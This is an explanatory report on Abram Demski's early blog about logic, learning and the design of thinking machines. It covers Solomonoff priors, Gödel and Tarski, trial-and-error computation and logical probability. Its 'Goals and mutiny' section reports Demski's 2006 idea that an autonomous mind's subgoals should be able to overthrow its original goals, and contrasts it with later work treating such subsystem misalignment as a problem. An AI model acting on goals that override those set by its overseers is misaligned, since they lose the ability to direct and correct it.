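# Abram Demski's early blog "The Futility of Emotion": logic, learning and the design of thinking machines

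## What was the blog, and what does a reader need to know to follow it?

*The Futility of Emotion* is a blog about artificial intelligence and logic that Abram Demski began on Google's Blogspot service in May 2006. Demski wanted to design an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to learn and reason across every kind of problem people handle. The first posts sketch such a machine, which learns by finding repeated patterns in its data. By late 2008 the subject was mostly mathematical logic. Demski had come to think that a machine could never learn some human concepts unless its language could express them, and logicians had proved theorems limiting what any one language can express.

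Demski is better known for his later work. In the autumn of 2016 he joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of AI smarter than people, as a research fellow. A short biography on MIRI's *Our Team* page, written while he was finishing a doctorate in computer science at the University of Southern California, lists an interest in the gaps in formal theories of rationality, especially in what people are doing when they reason half-formally about mathematics. His later research deals with logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about mathematical or logical facts that the available axioms or computing time do not settle. He also wrote *Embedded Agency* with the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, about agents that are part of the world they reason about.

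### The blog and its readers

The earliest post dates from 19 May 2006. Demski was writing for people who built AI programs at home. That July he opened a web forum for them, where he hoped working programmers, academic or not, would talk about theory. He also wrote often to the AGI mailing list, whose readers included people working on large general-purpose systems such as OpenCog and NARS.

On 24 November 2008 Demski posted on the blog a message he had just sent to the "everything list", a more philosophical group that discussed the idea that every possible universe exists. New members introduced themselves by describing their intellectual background, and Demski's introduction is the best short guide to what the blog was about by then. He reasoned that if every possible universe exists, one has to ask which universes are possible. A sensible answer is "the logically consistent ones", which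 raises the question of which logic to use.

By April 2009 Demski was trying to start his own mailing list, *One Logic*, open to anyone who knew some logic or was willing to learn it. A few regulars wrote most of its threads, which cover the liar paradox, set theory and the design of logical programming languages. The blog and the lists overlapped a good deal. He pasted emails into posts, and readers corrected him in the comments.

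Demski had moved to a second blog by 8 May 2010, when he sent the *One Logic* list a link to an essay there. In *Truth and AI* (2012), published on that blog, he calls *The Futility of Emotion* "my previous blog".

This report draws mostly on posts from May to December 2006, November and December 2008, and April 2009. In the last of these, *Thoughts on Guiding Inference* (2009), Demski argues that mathematicians keep naming new objects because names save memory and make later reasoning faster. He also posted in other months, and the late 2008 posts link to older ones, so the blog may well have covered subjects that don't appear in the months used here.

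### Learning from evidence

Most of Demski's proposals start from the same picture of learning. A learner has a hypothesis space, the set of all models of the world that it is able to consider. Before any data arrive it gives each model a probability, and these starting probabilities are its prior. As data come in, it multiplies the probability of each model by the probability which that model gave to what actually happened, then rescales so that the total is 1 again. This is Bayesian updating, and in symbols it is

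P(model | data) = P(data | model) × P(model) / P(data).

Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and the learner's prior is 90% for fair and 10% for two-headed. The coin then lands heads three times in a row. A fair coin does that one time in eight and a two-headed coin always does, so the weights become 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.1125 for fair and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for two-headed. After rescaling the weights to sum to 1, the probability that the coin is two-headed is about 47%. Five heads in a row would raise it to 78% and ten to 99%, while a single tail would reduce it to zero permanently.

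The example also shows how much the learner's conclusions depend on its hypothesis space. The coin might hide a mechanism that gives ten heads and then ten tails. The learner gave that possibility zero probability, and since updating only multiplies probabilities, no amount of evidence will raise it above zero.

It makes sense for the prior to favour simple models, because however much data a learner has, some very complicated model will always fit all of it perfectly and be useless for prediction. In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff turned this into an exact rule. The models are computer programs, each of which prints out a stream of data, and a program that is n bits long gets the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so every extra bit halves the weight. The prior probability that the data will begin with some string x is the sum of these weights over all programs whose output begins with x.

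Suppose the data so far are 01010101, and only two short programs fit. One prints "01" forever and is 10 bits long. The other prints "01" four times and then prints 1s forever, and is 16 bits long because it has to specify the switch. (The lengths are invented; real ones depend on the programming language.) Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹⁶, a ratio of 64 to 1, so the learner assigns a probability of 64/65, or about 98%, to the next digit being 0.

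This prior is attractive because it gives every program a weight above zero, including whichever one generates the data, if any does. A 100-bit program starts at 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but if each observation doubles its odds against its rivals, about a hundred observations give it even odds. In *2 Futures*, a post of 2 April 2009, Demski quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the corresponding limit to learning speed, which is that one more bit of data cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability.

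Demski nevertheless objected that the prior assumes some program generates the universe. In the message to the everything list, he granted that he could not say whether the actual universe is computable. But he argued that an uncomputable universe is at least conceivable, so a prior that deserves the name "universal" should give it some probability, even if a low one.

*2 Futures* also contains a scheme for running such a learner approximately. The machine gets a fixed computing time T between one bit of input and the next. It spends that time working backwards from the data to programs that could have printed them, then uses the best prediction it has found, giving more weight to shorter programs. Demski offered this as an answer to Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Legg had proved that a program guaranteed to learn every sequence up to a given level of complexity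 must itself be about that complex, where the complexity of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Demski argued that a simple program could avoid this limit if T were made larger. Legg replied in the comments that a larger T improves the predictions, but for any fixed T there are still sequences that the machine will never learn. Demski added the correction to the post.

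### Logic and its limits

The other half of the background is first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists" over individual things. Demski illustrates what it adds in *Back to AI* (21 December 2008), using the example of records for 3,000 patients. In the simple version, each record is a row of yes-or-no entries for 20 symptoms and 10 diseases, and the machine learns to predict one set from the other. In the harder version, the records contain logical descriptions of the symptoms and diseases, with no limit on the number of possible descriptions. Demski thought AI at the time handled the first kind of problem fairly well and was only starting on the second.

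First-order logic can express a rule such as "for all x and all y, if x lives with y and y has measles, then x is at risk". Add the facts that Ann lives with Ben and that Ben has measles, and one can use the proof rules to derive "Ann is at risk", even if neither name was in the records when the machine learned the rule. In 1929 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel proved his completeness theorem, which shows that these proof rules can derive everything that follows from the given axioms. It is easy to confuse with his more famous incompleteness theorem, which is about whether the axioms themselves are enough.

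It helps to understand the halting problem before that theorem. The halting problem is the question of whether a given program will ever stop. One program might search for two positive cubes that add up to a cube, and another for three positive fourth powers that add up to a fourth power. Each tries larger and larger totals and stops if it finds a solution. Mathematicians have known since the eighteenth century that no such cubes exist, so the first program runs forever. Leonhard Euler guessed that the second would too, but it stops at 422,481⁴, a total that Roger Frye found in 1988. Someone who watched the programs test totals up to 400,000³ and 400,000⁴ would have seen neither stop. Waiting can show only that a program halts, not that it will run forever.

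Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no cleverer method works for every case. If some program H could always determine whether a program halts on a given input, one could write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text, then loops forever if the answer is "halts" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". Either answer from H would be wrong when D is given its own text, so H cannot exist.

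This is also why nobody can compute Solomonoff's prior exactly. A short program may run for a billion steps without printing anything, and no general method can determine whether it will eventually print the data or never print anything. Demski's hopes rested on a looser kind of computation, which may revise its answer and eventually settles on the right one, but doesn't indicate when it has done so.

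Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 applies to any system of axioms for the whole numbers that is consistent, strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and explicit enough for a program to check its proofs. Gödel showed that for any such system, there is a sentence about whole numbers that the axioms neither prove nor refute. Turing's result gives a quick way to see why. "Program p never halts" can be written as a sentence about whole numbers. If the axioms proved every true sentence of this kind, one could solve the halting problem by running p while searching through all possible proofs, since eventually either p would stop or a proof that it never stops would turn up. But the halting problem has no solution, so some program runs forever although the axioms don't prove that it does. Adding the missing sentence as a new axiom doesn't make the system complete, because the theorem applies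 to the enlarged system as well.

The "little" puzzle, as Demski called it, is in what sense the numbers are well defined if no list of axioms captures them. He thought that the unprovable sentences have definite answers, which would take an infinite computation to reach. He disliked the alternative, that these sentences are neither true nor false, because it implies that in the undecidable cases there is no fact about whether a program halts. It seems hard to disagree with him, at least for a single program, which either stops at some step or does not.

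The "big" puzzle came from the Polish logician Alfred Tarski, who asked in the early 1930s what it would take to define truth for a precise language. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* explains, he separated the object language, L, which is the language under discussion, from the metalanguage, M, which contains the definition of truth. M also contains a copy of L and the means to talk about L's sentences. Tarski's undefinability theorem shows that this separation is unavoidable for sufficiently expressive languages.

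The language of arithmetic, L, has sentences such as "2 + 2 = 4" and "there is no largest prime". If every sentence is given a code number, L can express facts about its own sentences as facts about numbers. For instance, L has a formula that holds of exactly those numbers whose sentences can be proved from the usual axioms. But Tarski proved that L has no truth predicate of its own, meaning a formula that holds of exactly those numbers whose sentences are true. Adding the word "true" to L from outside creates a new language, M, and the same theorem applies to M, so M has no truth predicate for its own sentences either.

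In a familiar paradox, the sentence "This sentence is not true" seems to be true if it isn't and untrue if it is. Tarski's theorem means that a language with ordinary two-valued logic and enough arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, so it cannot express this one.

Gödel's theorem limits what one can prove, and Tarski's limits what one can express. For Demski's purposes, Tarski's was much worse. A machine that cannot prove some fact about numbers can still represent it, guess at it and gather evidence for it, but it can do none of this if its language cannot express the concepts involved. Demski wanted a logic that could refer to any mathematical structure, including the truths of that logic itself. But for any candidate logic L, expressing those truths takes a stronger language, which he labelled L+1. He told the everything list that Tarski's theorem "completely blocks my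 project". The proof relies on some broad assumptions, though, and Demski proposed to go through them and find one to reject.

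## What kind of thinking machine did the early posts describe?

The machine Demski described in 2006 learns by looking for repetition. He liked the idea because repetition is easy to program, and he thought that if intelligence is based on repetition, no barrier separates the human mind from a computer. He rewrote the design several times between May and December. The version he posted on 4 June is the easiest to follow and works in four stages.

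### From repeats to rules

The machine starts with static patterns, which are sequences that recur in exactly the same form. It counts short sequences, and when one appears more often than chance would explain, it replaces each occurrence with a name such as X. It then searches the shortened data in the same way, so it can build words from letters and phrases from words.

In December Demski suggested a test for "more often than chance", which is to divide the number of times a sequence occurs by the number of times it would occur in random data. In 10,000 random letters, any given three-letter sequence should occur about 10,000/26³ = 0.57 times. If "the" occurs 100 times, it scores about 176, and anything above 1 counts as worth noticing. (Demski slipped when he simplified this. His final formula multiplies by the size of the data and divides by 26³, when it should do the reverse.)

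He also saw that if a machine tests every possible sequence, many will pass by luck, and he guessed that about half would. His guess is close in this example. A sequence that appears even once scores 1.76, and about 43% of all three-letter sequences will appear at least once in 10,000 random letters. The test would need a much higher threshold, and Demski said he didn't know the proper mathematics for setting it.

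He warned other programmers not to stop at static patterns. A machine that only memorised repeats would be like a person who could only say numbers they had already heard, whereas people can multiply a 12-digit number they have never seen. So the second stage looks for variable patterns, which are sets of things that occur in the same contexts. A machine that has grouped the five vowels into one set can form the pattern "s, w, vowel, m", which covers "swim", "swam" and "swum". The pattern also covers the non-words "swom" and "swem", because a machine that generalises beyond its data will sometimes make mistakes. Static patterns can contain variable ones and vice versa, to any depth. Demski later found that Jason Hutchens had described a very similar system, the UpWrite Predictor, in 1999.

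The third stage looks for correlations. Suppose one variable pattern contains "he" and "they", and another contains "walks" and "walk". Four combinations are possible, but if only "he walks" and "they walk" ever appear, the machine can work out either word from the other. The fourth stage applies some function to the data and looks for patterns in the result. Demski's first post gives the example of 4, 9, 25, 49 and 121, the squares of successive primes. These numbers have no simple pattern as they stand, but a machine that remembers each one as the square of another number can look at 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 instead.

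By December he thought that a mind also needs rules, because a machine that knows only objects can predict only by completing them. If it sees part of a jaguar, it expects the rest. He suspected that people rely too much on this kind of prediction. People who want to test whether every card with a mark on its back is a diamond tend to check the diamonds. Checking diamonds can't refute the rule, because only a marked card of another suit would. Demski thought these people were trying to complete an object, the marked diamond, instead of testing a rule.

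### Things, relations and Lewis Carroll's grids

The examples so far are mostly strings of letters. To cover other kinds of data, Demski proposed in July to store everything as Things with relations. A Thing is a symbol with a list of relations to other Things. Each relation on the list is marked true or false, and any relation not listed is unknown. Joe might have two "child" relations, one to Ann and one to Ben, while a pixel has relations to its colour and its neighbours. Relation types are Things too, so the machine can record that "parent" is the opposite of "child".

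In this scheme a line of text, a photograph and a family tree differ only in how their members relate to each other, and one search procedure can work on all of them. The machine can also define classes by combining relations, for example "all children of people with jobs". AI researchers had been building similar networks of symbols since the 1960s. Demski's main addition was to build the machine's models from Things too, so it can search them for patterns just as it searches its data.

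He turned for rules to Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, who taught logic with a board and coloured counters. A board for books might have four squares, one for each combination of new or old with English or foreign. A red counter in a square means that at least one such book exists, and a grey counter means that none does. If some old books exist and the "old, English" square has a grey counter, there must be some old foreign books. Demski preferred this to modern notation because the board works as a model of the situation, whereas a formula is only a statement about it.

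Carroll's players get their information from sentences, but Demski's machine has to work out for itself where the counters go. It places a red counter on any combination it remembers occurring, since that combination must be possible. To place a grey counter, which marks a combination as impossible, it uses statistics, waiting until the combination should have turned up by chance and checking that it still hasn't. More specific rules take longer to learn. The machine can conclude fairly soon that a certain flower never opens when it is cloudy, but it needs far more data to conclude that the flower never opens when it is cloudy, the ground is dry and the temperature is below 60°F.

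The grids also grow quickly, because each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of squares. With 20 variables, a grid has more than a million. Demski proposed looking at a few variables at a time and using the static patterns to choose which situations get a grid. The machine can then find variable patterns by comparing the finished grids, so it no longer needs a separate mechanism for them. If the grids for "cat" and "dog" look alike, the two words belong to the same variable pattern. "Dog" can belong with "hamster" in one respect and with "hound" in another.

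### Elegance times utility

A machine that can build so many models needs a way to choose between them. Demski proposed one on 27 September 2006 in *Much Later, Much Better*, a list of 23 numbered points. He defined a model's "utility" as the probability of the data given that model. A model that memorised the data would get a perfect score on utility alone, so he multiplied utility by "elegance", the probability of arriving at the model by choosing its statements at random. The product is Bayes' rule without the final rescaling, although Demski doesn't mention Bayes in the post.

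Suppose that each observation falls into one of 10 equally likely states. A blank model rules nothing out, so its elegance is 1 and it gives each observation a probability of 1/10. A stricter model rules out two states. Each exclusion counts as a random pick from 10 states and divides the elegance by 10, so the elegance is 1/100. Each observation in the remaining states now has a probability of 1/8, which is 1.25 times as high. After 20 such observations, the stricter model gives the whole series a probability 1.25²⁰ ≈ 87 times as high, which doesn't yet make up for its elegance being 100 times lower. After the 21st, the ratio is 108 and the stricter model has the higher utility. If an excluded state ever turns up, the stricter model's utility drops to zero and the machine has to abandon it.

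The post's general formula is inverted. Demski wrote that elegance equals the number of states raised to the power of the number of statements, which here would give 10² = 100 instead of 1/100, and every added complication would raise a model's score. His explanation just before the formula gives each statement a probability of 1/10, which shows that he meant the reciprocal.

Even the corrected score can easily mislead. At 21 observations the odds are only 108 to 100, and the machine chooses which states to exclude after seeing the data. If all 10 states are equally likely, there is a 29% chance that at least two will be missing from the first 21 observations. A model that wrongly rules them out would then score higher. The error would probably show up soon, since each new observation has a one-in-five chance of landing in one of the two excluded states.

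Because models are data, the machine can also make a model of a model, which Demski called a metamodel. Suppose the 10 states are the numbers from 1 to 10, and a model rules out all five even ones. Listing them carries a penalty factor of 10⁵ = 100,000. But the machine can describe the list with a metamodel that restricts its entries to even numbers. The restriction carries a penalty factor of 2, and the factor for each entry then falls from 10 to 5, for a total of 2 × 5⁵ = 6,250. Ruling out half the states doubles the probability of each observation, so the gain exceeds the penalty after 17 observations for the plain list and after 13 for the list with a metamodel. The machine therefore learns a regular rule faster than an arbitrary one, which seems desirable.

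All these models treat a state as possible until the machine rules it out. Demski also described the opposite, an "existence-model", which allows only states that have already been observed. It starts as a list of those states and then generalises, giving up some utility for simplicity. He thought that nobody could fully reconcile the two kinds, because they rest on different assumptions about the world. He could only hope that they would converge as the machine learned more. He also admitted that multiplying elegance by utility was "a fundamentally unjustifiable step" that a learner has to take anyway.

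### Judging the ways of making models

Two weeks later, in *Metamodels* (12 October 2006), he asked whether anyone could do better. The post compares two proposals for a general learner, AIXI by Marcus Hutter and OOPS by Jürgen Schmidhuber. As Demski described them, both look for a program that reproduces the data exactly. AIXI prefers the shortest such program and OOPS the fastest. Which is right depends on whether the universe runs on a short program or a fast one.

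Nobody knows that program, but physicists know some of its regularities, so one could treat the laws of physics as data and ask what sort of process would have produced them. Answering that requires deciding which patterns in the laws are good, and that decision already needs a method for judging models. The choice between AIXI and OOPS therefore depends on another choice of the same kind, and the argument can repeat forever.

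Demski's descriptions of the two systems are not quite right. AIXI is a theoretical agent that picks actions to earn as much reward as possible, and the post leaves this out. AIXI also predicts with Solomonoff's prior, which gives longer programs some weight, rather than selecting the shortest program. Demski was right that no computer could run AIXI in full, though Hutter also defined a version with limits on time and program length.

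The errors about OOPS are larger. Demski mixed it up with Schmidhuber's "speed prior", which was discussed in the same 2003 paper. The speed prior weights programs by length and running time. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, and doubling the running time roughly halves it too. OOPS, the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, searches for programs that solve a series of problems. It gives more testing time to the more probable programs and reuses earlier solutions, and it needs only a way to check whether a program has solved the problem. In one of Schmidhuber's experiments, it learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with up to 30 disks after training on a simpler task.

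None of this undermines the regress, which needs only two priors that disagree. A better reply is that the choice of prior matters less than Demski feared, at least for prediction. Solomonoff's prior covers every computable way of predicting, including the speed prior. If a 500-bit program can compute the speed prior, then the probability Solomonoff's prior gives the data is lower than the speed prior's by a factor of at most about 2⁵⁰⁰, however much data comes in. Averaged over enough observations, that difference becomes negligible.

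But the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone has to choose the language, so the regress remains in that choice. An agent that acts may never overcome a bad choice of language. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that, with some languages, AIXI never departs from a fixed routine because it is too sure that doing so would ruin it. It therefore never gets the evidence that would correct this belief.

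Demski wrote the next day that he disliked his conclusion. He wanted every part of his AI "to follow logically from the basic purpose". He settled for requiring that a learner be able to produce any model and that it score models on both utility and elegance. He knew that programmers often guard against memorisation by holding back some data for a later test, but he preferred to judge a model by how it looks. That preference is also a prior, so the regress applies to it too.

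### Where theory stops helping

By 2008 he had given up some of that ambition. On 7 March he replied to an article by the AGI researcher Richard Loosemore, who argued that a mind is probably a complex system, meaning one whose overall behaviour nobody can derive from its local rules. If so, nobody can work backwards from the behaviour they want to the rules that would produce it. Loosemore concluded that researchers should build and test many systems instead of spending years on one derived mathematically.

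Demski accepted that such systems exist, but he distinguished two ways a derivation can fail. Any given set of axioms leaves some mathematical facts unprovable. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had shown that these include nearly all the digits of the probability that a random program halts. In other cases, the only way to get the answer is to run the system. Demski thought that AI mostly faces the second problem, and that this is no argument against theory. A program that searches for the best plan is useful because its designer can't predict which plan it will find.

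He then conceded that a machine dealing with the whole human world can't search through everything, so it must approximate at every step, and that good approximations rarely follow from the statement of a problem. He concluded that theory can define the general problem, including the choice of prior, and can handle narrow applications, but he expected that researchers would have to experiment to build AGI in practice. This division between theory and experiment seems fair, and it gives theory a much smaller role than he had hoped for in 2006.

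*Back to AI*, from that December, shows what theory could still contribute. Demski wanted to extend methods that work on a fixed list of variables to data with any number of objects and relations. A program that treats every pixel of a picture as a separate variable has to learn what an egg looks like separately for each position. If it studies 10-by-10 squares instead, it can learn about eggs from a single picture, but it won't notice if every picture has an egg in the top right corner. Adding each square's location as another variable solves that problem.

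The same trick works on any data made up of objects and relations. The program picks 10 objects at random and records their properties and how they relate. But most random samples are useless. In a random sample of 10 letters from a text of 10,000, the chance of getting any two neighbouring letters is below 1%, so the samples would hardly ever contain a piece of a word.

Demski himself suggested combining deep belief networks with cellular automata. Deep belief networks are a kind of layered neural network that Geoffrey Hinton had recently made practical, and cellular automata are grids where every cell follows the same rule. The learner would assume that hidden cells lie behind the visible data and obey the same rule, much as the laws of physics hold everywhere. With hidden objects and relations, a model can represent any computable pattern. Demski joked that he had needed nearly 20 paragraphs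 of introduction for one paragraph of idea, and he didn't explain in the post how the machine would find the rule.

### Goals and mutiny

On 21 May 2006, Demski divided a complete mind into four activities: induction finds patterns, deduction extends them, emotion creates goals, and planning works out how to reach them. He used "emotion" to mean a process in which people first like a thing because it brings them pleasure, but in time come to see it as good for its own sake. He thought that ethics begins this way.

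He treated honesty separately. People can say things to get what they want, but he thought that by default they say what is on their minds, and that a machine could have the same default. His model was the pocket calculator, which always displays the result it has computed and has no goals. A more capable version might be told that the day is sunny and reply that there can't be many clouds. It would need to reason and to judge which facts are relevant, but it would not need goals. He thought a machine with both goals and a habit of truth-telling was also possible, but much harder to build.

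The post of 21 December adds a layer for action. A central actor handles each new task, then turns the regular parts into habits, which work as semi-independent subordinates and free it to think about more abstract matters. But if nothing can replace the central actor, the machine must keep its original definition of pleasure and pain forever. For a "full, autonomous mind", Demski therefore wanted the chain of command to "allow for mutiny". A subgoal could overthrow the goal it was meant to serve, as when someone befriends a person who is useful to them and later helps that friend to their own disadvantage. He expected many applications to leave this out, because their owners would prefer a machine that follows its orders.

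Twelve years later, *Embedded Agency* described a similar situation in its section on "subsystem alignment". An agent that can't solve a problem directly may search for something that can, and the search may produce a component with its own goal, which then works against the agent as a whole. Demski and Garrabrant treat this as a problem to prevent, whereas in 2006 Demski saw it as the way a mind comes to have its own values. Also, the subgoal in the 2006 post at first serves the original goal, while the component in *Embedded Agency* may never have shared the agent's goal. *Embedded Agency* doesn't cite the old post, so the connection is only a resemblance.

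Demski did not treat a mutiny, or AI in general, as dangerous in the 2006 posts. He took up the subject in April 2009 in a post called *Some Numbers*, where he put the chance of "Really Bad Things" at about 3.7%. This was the average of his estimates for AI arriving within 5 to 10 years (0.1%), 10 to 15 years (1%) and 15 to 20 years (10%). The risk rises with time because later machines would have more computing power to exploit. He therefore favoured fast, open research at first, and thought the priority should shift sometime between 2015 and 2020 to a safe set of goals for the first sufficiently good algorithm.

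## How could a machine reason about mathematics it cannot prove?

On 28 March 2008 Demski posted an argument about how people can think about mathematical objects that no list of axioms fully describes. He concluded that people make fallible guesses and correct them, and that an AGI would have to do the same.

### What axioms leave open

The post starts from Skolem's paradox. The usual axioms of set theory prove that some sets are uncountable, meaning that no list numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on can include all their members. But the Norwegian logician Thoralf Skolem, building on work by Leopold Löwenheim, had proved that if first-order axioms like these are true of anything, they are also true of some countable structure. So if the axioms of set theory describe anything, they also describe a collection of "sets" that can be listed in this way, even though one of those sets fits the definition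 of "uncountable".

This is not a contradiction, because "uncountable" means that no complete list of a set's members exists, and the small collection contains no such list, although one exists outside it. But this does show that the axioms don't fix what "uncountable" means.

The whole numbers have the same problem. Take any true first-order axioms for them, add a new name c, and add the statements c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. A proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of these statements, and those are all true if c is a large enough ordinary number. So there is no contradiction, and by Gödel's completeness theorem some structure satisfies the whole list. It contains a "number" larger than every ordinary one. Demski thought this slightly worse than Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A new axiom can settle any particular unprovable sentence, but no set of first-order axioms gets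 rid of the extra numbers.

Second-order logic, which can also make statements about every set of numbers, does exclude them. But no program can list everything that follows from second-order axioms. Demski argued that any usable proof rules for second-order logic amount to first-order logic applied to sets, which leaves the same gaps.

Demski mistakenly wrote that Gödel's incompleteness theorem doesn't apply to first-order logic because first-order logic is too weak to represent its own rules. The proof rules of first-order logic are complete, but the standard axioms of arithmetic are first-order and can represent their own proof rules, so the theorem applies to them. His *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) gets this right. The error doesn't damage his argument, which depends only on the extra numbers.

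### Guessing and revising

Demski suggested that people do something like limit computation, because he didn't want to conclude that they have a magical ability to grasp numbers. In limit computation, a machine may change its answer as long as it eventually stops changing it. Such a machine can solve the halting problem by answering "never halts", running the program, and changing its answer to "halts" if the program halts. It changes its answer at most once and always ends up right. For the program that searches for three fourth powers that add up to a fourth power, it answers "never halts" until the search reaches 422,481⁴. For the program that searches for two cubes that add up to a cube, its first answer is correct, but someone watching the machine would never learn that the answer was final.

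The idea was more than forty years old. The philosopher Hilary Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, asked what a procedure could decide if it could change its mind any finite number of times and nobody could tell when it had finished. E. Mark Gold published the same idea in the same issue of *The Journal of Symbolic Logic*. In symbols, a computable function f(x, y) gives the guess about x at time y, and the final answer is

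lim f(x, y) as y → ∞,

which must be 1 if the correct answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Demski linked to the idea under Putnam's name for it, "trial-and-error predicate".

Putnam also studied how many times a machine must change its answer to a question. To decide whether program A halts and program B doesn't, a machine can start with "no", switch to "yes" if A halts, and switch back if B halts later. That takes at most two changes. To decide whether an even number of the first n programs halt, the obvious machine switches its answer each time one of them halts, so it may need n changes.

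Demski concluded that an AI built on infallible logic could never understand mathematics, whereas one that reasoned fallibly might. This seems promising for halting, because the machine counts actual steps and the extra numbers play no part. It is less convincing for sets. Putnam used the result that any consistent first-order sentence is true of some structure made of whole numbers whose relations a trial-and-error machine can decide. *On the Arithmetical Complexity of Models* traces this result to David Hilbert and Paul Bernays in 1939. A version of set theory can be written as a single sentence, so if set theory is consistent, a limit computer could produce the kind of countable imitation that Skolem described. The ability to revise answers therefore doesn't by itself give a machine the intended meaning of "uncountable".

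No limit computer can determine, for every limit computation, whether it settles. In the post, Demski imagined a stronger machine that could consult limit computers, then a still stronger one, with ever larger infinities of computing time. He wondered whether a machine with "as large an infinity as it likes" could compute every well-defined value, and thought it sounded reasonable. But in 2000 Joel David Hamkins and Andy Lewis had already shown that one natural version of such a machine, which can run for any infinite length of time, can't solve its own halting problem.

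### The basic hyperlogic

On 16 June Demski replaced these speculations with a definite scheme in *A Basic Hyperlogic* (2008). He wanted the rules for handling a symbol to show what it means, so that someone looking inside the machine could say, "this symbol must stand for that mathematical object, because the machine treats it the way one should treat that object."

The scheme relies on the arithmetical hierarchy, which classifies statements about whole numbers by how many times they alternate between "for all" and "there exists". Logicians write Π for statements that begin with "for all" and Σ for those that begin with "there exists". Demski's level numbers are one higher than the standard ones.

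| Demski's level | Standard name | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Computable | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| 2 | Π₁ | This program never halts |
| 2 | Σ₁ | This program halts |
| 3 | Π₂ | This program halts on every input |
| 3 | Σ₂ | There is an input on which this program never halts |
| 4 | Σ₃ | Beyond some number, this program halts on every input |

The machine decides a first-level statement by calculating. For a second-level statement, it tests cases until it finds one that decides the statement or accepts that none exists. Demski compared this to science, where people accept a hypothesis that has survived their best attempts to refute it. For a third-level statement, the machine tests second-level cases in the same way, and the pattern continues at higher levels.

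Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is on Demski's second level. The machine tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and a single failure would refute the conjecture. The twin prime conjecture is on the third level because it is the claim that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2. A counterexample would be a number with no such pair above it, but the machine can never confirm one by testing, since a pair might still turn up.

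These rules test cases without using proof. Demski justified this by claiming that logic cannot determine truths beyond the second level. That claim is too strong, because Euclid proved a third-level statement, "For every number there exists a larger prime." The correct claim is that no single set of proof rules settles every statement on these levels.

The scheme can fail on the statement "this program halts on every input". Suppose the machine runs the program on each input in turn, answering "no" while the program is running and briefly answering "yes" each time the program halts. If the program halts on every input, the machine's answer will keep changing forever.

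No cleverer procedure works in all cases. Suppose a procedure G could take any program's text and eventually settle on the right answer to whether the program halts on every input. One could then write a program Q that, on input n, runs G on Q's own text and halts as soon as G outputs "no" at some step after the nth. If G settles on "yes", it outputs "no" only finitely many times, so Q runs forever on any large enough input and "yes" is wrong. If G settles on "no", it keeps outputting "no", so Q halts on every input and "no" is wrong too. Putnam proved that trial and error can decide a question exactly when it is both Σ₂ and Π₂. Whether a program halts on every input is Π₂ but not Σ₂.

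Demski accepted that any technique would fail in some cases. He left open how the machine should divide its time, for example between testing many cases briefly and testing a few at length. He considered this question "not too important", but it is the difficult part. *Limiting Recursion and the Arithmetic Hierarchy* (Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur, 1975) showed that repeated limits reach every level of the hierarchy. Two limits are enough here. The first lets the running time grow without end, to find out whether the program halts on all of the first n inputs, and the second lets n grow.

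A real machine has only one sequence of stages, so it must increase n and the running time together. Suppose that at stage n it runs the program for 2ⁿ steps on each of the first n inputs. A program that takes 3ⁿ steps on input n halts on every input, but the machine answers "no" at every stage.

The post also leaves open how to handle inconclusive evidence. On the higher levels, even a decisive case may turn out to be wrong, so the machine might do better to keep looking for others. Demski asked, "If several were found, how should we represent the increase in certainty?"

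### From verdicts to probabilities

An obvious way to represent uncertainty about a statement the machine cannot prove is with a probability. In September 2009 Demski sketched a suitable prior in *prior over assertions*, a message to the *One Logic* list. Solomonoff's prior gives more weight to shorter programs, and Demski wanted to do the same for sets of axioms. But the machine may use a set of axioms to make predictions for a long time before it derives a contradiction from them and has to withdraw the set's weight. The probabilities still converge, because the machine adds each set's weight at most once and withdraws it at most once.

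*Logical Prior Probability* gives a full definition of the probability of a first-order sentence. A generator produces random sentences, with shorter ones generally more likely. The machine adds each sentence to a growing theory unless it contradicts the sentences already there. This process never ends, and for any sentence A, the theory eventually includes either A or its negation. The probability of A is the chance that the theory eventually includes A.

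Suppose the generator has only four sentences, all equally likely: A, not A, B, and "if B then A". If it draws A first, A is true, and if it draws "not A" first, A is false. If it draws either of the other two first, two of the three sentences not yet drawn would make A true, so the chance of A is 2/3. The overall probability of A is 1/4 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 7/12, or about 58%. A is more likely than its negation because B and "if B then A" together imply it.

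Demski proved that these probabilities obey the usual laws. Provable sentences have probability 1 and refutable ones 0, and if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. But no machine can carry out the process exactly, because it can't always tell whether a new sentence is consistent with the others. Demski's approximation builds one random theory after another and spends a little longer each time looking for contradictions. It counts how many theories contain A and how many contain its negation, and the proportion approaches the true probability. (The program in the paper has a slip. It checks the last sentence drawn even if the machine has just rejected that sentence, so it could count a refutable A as a success. The comments in the code show what Demski meant.)

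The procedure is also a limit computation, but it requires less than the hyperlogic did. The probability of "this program halts on every input" always settles on a value, because that value doesn't have to match the truth. If the axioms leave the question open, the value can be between 0 and 1.

The prior also limits learning from examples more than one might like. Suppose the theory already contains the axioms of arithmetic, and some "for all" statement is true but doesn't follow from them, although each of its instances does, by calculation. The sentence "There is a counterexample" is still consistent with the theory, because the counterexample could be one of the extra numbers that first-order axioms can't exclude. If the generator has a one-in-a-thousand chance of drawing that sentence next, the probability of the "for all" statement can never exceed 99.9%, however many instances the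 machine checks. Demski acknowledged the problem in the paper.

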